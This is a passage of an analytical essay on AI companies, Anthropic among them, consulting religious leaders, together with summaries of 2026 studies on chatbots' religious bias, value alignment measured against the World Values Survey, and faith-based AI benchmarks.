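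Some critics accuse Anthropic of "ethics washing", or using the moral seriousness of religion to improve its image. The people who attended mostly disagree. Green calls the company sincere and argues that religious thinkers would soon have noticed if it were not. The Decoder reports that McGuire and Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, also thought its interest was genuine. Their attendance gives their views some weight, but Anthropic chose its guests, and they can judge how well the company listens more easily than what its engineers do afterward.

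Brian Boyd, who works with American religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, saw "some aspect of PR" in the companies' outreach, along with a belated sense of obligation and some earnest questioning. Religious allies can be useful for more than publicity. In March 2026, the month of the first meeting, American Catholic ethicists filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over the company's refusal to let its models power autonomous weapons. The Vatican had opposed such weapons since 2013, so the ethicists already had reason to take this position without a meeting.

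Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that it makes sense to investigate what executives really mean and would rather judge what companies do, given what their business rewards. That seems the better approach. Hosting fifteen people for two days costs almost nothing for a company that The Decoder valued at $380 billion. It would be more telling if Anthropic followed religious advice that lost it customers, or published advice it had rejected. Véliz also worries that religious language around AI could encourage tribal thinking and give executives more power to inspire obedience.

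### Whether to build at all

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that participants in these conversations take the technology as given and ask only how to make it good. Baker wants people to ask first whether anyone should build it. The Saami Council made the same complaint about SCoPEx.

Anthropic's own statements support Baker. At the Vatican, co-founder Chris Olah said that leaders across traditions shared the conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well", which leaves out those who think it should not come. Askell and Carlsmith defend the company's work as a bet that it is better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless. They concede that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure.

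A defender of these consultations can reply that a company should not be the one to decide whether its industry should exist, because it has an obvious interest in the answer. On this view, governments should decide, and religious leaders can consistently press them to do so while advising Anthropic, just as someone who opposes a new motorway can still tell its engineers where children cross the road. But the engineers must not then report that local people helped to plan the motorway, and an AI company that cites its talks with clergy should be equally careful not to overstate what the clergy agreed to.

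### Which kind of religion?

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, raised a different objection in October 2026. He told Fortune that people commonly think of religion as a rule book, which fits scriptural religions, in practice mostly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. A company that looks for moral principles in religion will therefore favour those traditions. It may distort others, whose followers do not see them primarily as systems of ethics. For example, a family may tend its ancestors' graves out of duty to those particular people and have no general principle to give an engineer.

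Some evidence supports Keane's fear of bias. The two clergy who commented on the constitution were Catholic, and the first meeting was entirely Christian. None of the thirteen religious organisations named at the New York roundtable represents an Indigenous religion or Chinese folk religion. However, the April meeting was broader, and Sullivan found Anthropic's engagement with religion more rigorous than that of other technology companies. In the constitution, Anthropic also generally prefers judgement to strict rules, so it does not treat ethics simply as a rule book.

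The psychologist David DeSteno doubts that religion can help much. According to the Taipei Times column, he argues that religion changes people through physical practices such as fasting and communal prayer, which an AI cannot perform because it has no body. Al Marzouqi and Shields accept that nobody can make a machine virtuous in the way a monk is. They answer that companies will give their models values anyway, and that the real question is who determines them.

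That is a good answer to DeSteno, but the Covenant faces a harder question because companies still decide those values after every meeting. Greg Cootsona, who runs the advisory group AI and Faith, remembers Anthropic's staff admitting that the questions had become "too big for us". If the staff meant it, religious leaders have some bargaining power. They could agree to attend only if the company published their advice and its response. If it refused, they could stay away and tell their congregations why.

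## How chatbots treat different religions, and how users respond

Outsiders cannot easily tell how AI companies use advice from clergy, but anyone can ask a chatbot a religious question and study the answer. ChatGPT alone receives about 70 million religious questions a week, 45% of them about Islam and 34% about Christianity, according to OpenAI figures in Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026). The Future of Life Institute complains that a narrow group has given AI systems its own values. Chatbots' answers to religious questions do lean, but not always toward that group's values.

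### Advice on changing religion

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, tested whether AI models treat conversions in opposite directions alike. Posing as a lifelong member of one religion who now felt drawn to another, they asked each model for its thoughts. They covered 14 identities: Catholic, evangelical Protestant, mainline Protestant, Latter-day Saint, Jehovah's Witness, Sunni, Shiite, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh, Bahá'í, atheist and agnostic. They put all 182 possible conversions, counting each direction separately, to 20 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and collected 3,640 answers.

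GPT 5.4, one of the 20 models, then rated every answer from 1 (strongly discourages the conversion) to 7 (strongly encourages it). To check these ratings, six people rated 28 of the answers. GPT 5.4 was within one point of their consensus 88% of the time.

For each religion, Israelsen and colleagues compared a model's average score for joining with its average score for leaving. If a model averaged 5 for joining Sikhism and 3 for leaving it, it favoured Sikhism by 2 points. A model's asymmetry is the average size of this gap across all 14 identities, regardless of direction. A model that encouraged or discouraged every conversion equally would score zero.

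All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. The odds that a model would encourage someone to join were 67% lower for the Witnesses than for Catholicism, and the odds that it would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher. On average, the models also favoured Sikhs and Bahá'ís and disfavoured atheists and agnostics. The odds that a model would support someone leaving atheism were about twice those for leaving Catholicism.

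Models often disagreed about the other religions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured Buddhism, while GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions, while every other company's models tended to encourage them. Grok 4.20 was the most lopsided, and more than a fifth of its answers about each religion contained strong encouragement or discouragement.

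The models more readily helped people leave atheism than adopt it, which fits poorly with the view that secular engineers have passed their disbelief on to their products. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that the differences between models come from the later stages of training, when a company shapes how its model answers. That is plausible, but the companies also start from different collections of text.

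Israelsen and colleagues do not claim that every asymmetry is a bias. When they posed as a Protestant drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, GPT 5.4 warned about shunning and limits on dissent, which are real drawbacks. But an accurate warning can still be unfair if the model omits comparable drawbacks of other religions. Their scoring instructions described the task as detecting bias, and they could not rule out that this influenced the ratings. They used one short scenario with no earlier conversation, and did not test whether the advice changed anyone's mind. In a smaller test of three models, different wording shifted the scores somewhat but did not change the overall pattern.

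The simple averages are also skewed because each religion's average for leaving excludes that religion as a destination. Suppose a model scores 2 for joining the Witnesses and 4.5 for every other conversion. Its average for leaving the Witnesses is 4.5, but its average for leaving Catholicism is only 4.3, because one of the 13 destinations is the Witnesses. The model would seem slightly more supportive of people leaving the Witnesses, although its scores depend only on which religion they join.

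### Comparing models with the World Values Survey

Other researchers use the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about God, family, work and government. They ask a model the survey's questions and measure how far its answers are from those of people in each country.

Suppose the question is how important religion is, and a model answers "not very important".

| Answer | Share of the country's people | Steps from the model's answer | Share × steps |
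|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| Rather important | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Not very important | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Not at all important | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |

On average, people's answers are 1.5 steps from the model's on a scale three steps long, so the distance is 1.5 ÷ 3, or 0.5. If the model answered "rather important" instead, the distance would fall to 0.3. Its best possible answer, "very important", would still leave a distance of 0.23, because people in the country disagree and one answer can't match them all.

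*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) used this measure for questions with ordered answers. The researchers put 101 questions to four models in seven languages, covering 13 countries. When the user mentioned being from a country, GPT-5.4's answers changed but came only 0.007 closer to that country's answers, on average. When GPT-5.4 was asked to predict how someone from the country would answer, it came 0.073 closer, and 0.187 closer on religion and science. GPT-5.4 can therefore predict much of what people in Jordan or India believe about God, but it makes little use of this when a Jordanian or an Indian asks for the model's own view.

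A locally built model can be less accurate than a general one. Jais, a small model designed for Arabic, made worse predictions for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco than any of the four general models.

Another method places models on a map of the world's cultures. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators behind the map, which include the importance of God, trust in other people and attitudes to abortion. Researchers convert each answer into its distance above or below the human average, then average the results for each axis, according to *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026). *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Tao and colleagues, who found that five GPT models came closest to English-speaking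 and Protestant European countries. "Protestant" is a historical label here, and the group includes some of the world's least religious countries, such as Sweden. The finding by Tao and colleagues fits the complaint about a narrow group much better than the conversion results do.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people on ten basic values, such as tradition, security and self-direction. Most models' values differed more from those of their closest country than any two countries' values differed from each other. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model's closest country can still be far from it. Many models' answers also varied less than those of any country's people. That is less surprising, since one person answering the same questions repeatedly would also vary less than a whole country.

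Wedgwood and colleagues point out that matching a country's answers is not a moral ideal. If most people in a country thought that wives should obey their husbands, a model that gave the same answer would match the country well, but many of its women would still object to it.

### Benchmarks built by religious institutions

The conversion study is part of the AllFaith Benchmark, a set of tests from a consortium of four American universities: Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). According to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), one reason for building it is that only 0.2% of more than 12,000 papers on AI bias deal with religion. The consortium has no Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist university, although nearly half of the religious questions users ask ChatGPT concern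 Islam. Deseret News' *studies find religious bias in ai models* (2026) reports that the consortium is asking leaders of other religions which answers they want AI to get right.

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty et al., 2026) tested whether models bring up religion when the user has not. The study asked 27 models 150 questions about matters such as grief, forgiveness and whether to end an affair with a co-worker. About 8% of answers mentioned a religion, religious practice or religious leader, and even a brief mention earned full marks.

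The consortium also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect religion to come up. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that they expected it 59% of the time for questions about grief, while models mentioned it 16% of the time. For questions about ethics, the figures were 45% and 5%.

The gap is this wide partly because the researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 where people's expectations and models' answers differed most. They also asked people to imagine a conversation between two ordinary people, but someone who would welcome a friend's suggestion to pray may not welcome a chatbot's. The scoring is debatable too. One answer that Wingate and colleagues present as silent on religion suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". They fault another for giving the age of the universe without mentioning creation narratives, though many believers who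 ask that question just want the number. They also list grief both among the topics where models mention religion most and among those where models mention it least.

Grok 4.20 was one of the two best models on this test and the worst on conversions, so training a model to mention religion more often would not necessarily make it fairer. The consortium's researchers accept that mentioning religion unprompted can feel like proselytising. They want models to recognise when religion is relevant without assuming that the user wants it.

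*Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), from the evangelical network The Gospel Coalition, graded 46 models on theological reliability, ethics, emotional attachment and knowledge of the Bible. Graham and Noble consider pluralism an unhelpful default for basic questions of theology or ethics, though they think a "principled" pluralism could be a real improvement. Ethics scores changed significantly when they added "according to Christianity" to a question.

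That finding suggests a solution to a problem with such benchmarks. Christian teaching about Jesus contradicts Muslim teaching, so a model that states one view as fact cannot satisfy both a Christian and a Muslim examiner. It could satisfy both by explaining what each religion teaches, or by answering according to the religion the user names.

### Do users care about an AI's values?

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues asked 73 Indians and 76 Americans to write two short texts each, such as a piece about a favourite food or a request for leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore. About a quarter of the participants received no information about the AI's values. The rest saw a bar chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. Some saw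 it at the start, some after answering the same questions themselves, and some with their own answers alongside.

The AI supplied 36% of the finished text among people who saw no chart and 24%, about a third less, among those who saw the chart at the start. Reliance on the AI was 20% lower on average across all three groups that saw a chart, but only the drop in the group that saw it at the start was statistically significant. Even that result is less certain than it looks, because the test treated each person's two texts as if different people had written them. Showing people their own values next to the AI's did not reduce reliance any further.

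Among people who saw a chart, those whose social values differed more from the AI's relied on it less. Differences over religion had no detectable association with reliance, perhaps because nobody had to write about religion. A devout Hindu might accept a chatbot's phrasing in a work email but not in a funeral prayer.

The experiment cannot show that people were objecting to the AI's values. Gao and colleagues found that most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so people may have reacted more to the chart than to the suggestions. No group saw a chart about something else, such as the AI's factual errors, which might have made people just as wary. If the result holds up, companies that profit from heavy use have a reason not to display their models' values, even though displaying them would leave users better informed.

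### Three meanings of equal treatment

A company that wanted to treat every religion equally would still have to decide what equal treatment means. For example, it would have to decide how its chatbot should respond when a lifelong Catholic says she feels drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses and asks what it thinks.

| Meaning of equal treatment | What the chatbot might answer | What could go wrong |
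|---|---|---|
| The same answer to everyone | Take your time, read about both religions and talk to people you trust | She may not learn that Witnesses could shun her if she joined and later left |
| Each tradition as its members would describe it | Witnesses believe they have restored the faith of the first Christians; Catholics believe that Christ founded their Church | She does not hear from people who have left either religion |
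| An answer suited to the user | Advice that fits her beliefs and what she hopes to find | The chatbot may misjudge her beliefs or tell her what she wants to hear |

A chatbot that gave everyone the same answer would score perfectly on the conversion test, but its answer would be of little use to someone considering conversion. A better approach would be to cover the same topics for every conversion, such as beliefs, duties and what happens to people who leave. The content would still differ because the religions differ, so a model that applied this rule fairly might look biased on the test.

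Chatbots would correct many mistakes if they described religions as their members do. Rabbi Daniel Feldman of Yeshiva University told the Athens summit on AI that he was tired of hearing that kosher food is food a rabbi has blessed. But members disagree, and outsiders may see some facts differently. A Jehovah's Witness elder may call shunning loving discipline, while a woman whose parents no longer speak to her may call it cruelty.

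When a user is considering a change of religion, it is unclear which beliefs a chatbot's answer should suit. David Wingate of Brigham Young University asks whether a model will help a user known to be Buddhist to be the best Buddhist they can be. That principle doesn't settle the case of a Catholic drawn to agnosticism, whose upbringing and present feelings favour different answers. In the conversion study, Llama 4 Maverick advised such a user to explore their doubts through prayer and scripture, in keeping with their Catholic past, while DeepSeek Chat v3.1 supported the wishes of an atheist drawn to Sikhism by calling this a positive step.

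Guessing a user's religion from their country would be worse, since a Jordanian may be a Christian or a secret atheist. The chatbot could ask users, but some can't answer safely.

A reasonable default would be for a chatbot to cover the same topics for every religion, attribute each description to the people who hold it, and adapt its answer only to what the user has chosen to reveal. This would disappoint believers who want a chatbot to defend what they see as the truth, and religious bodies that would prefer it to leave out what former members say.
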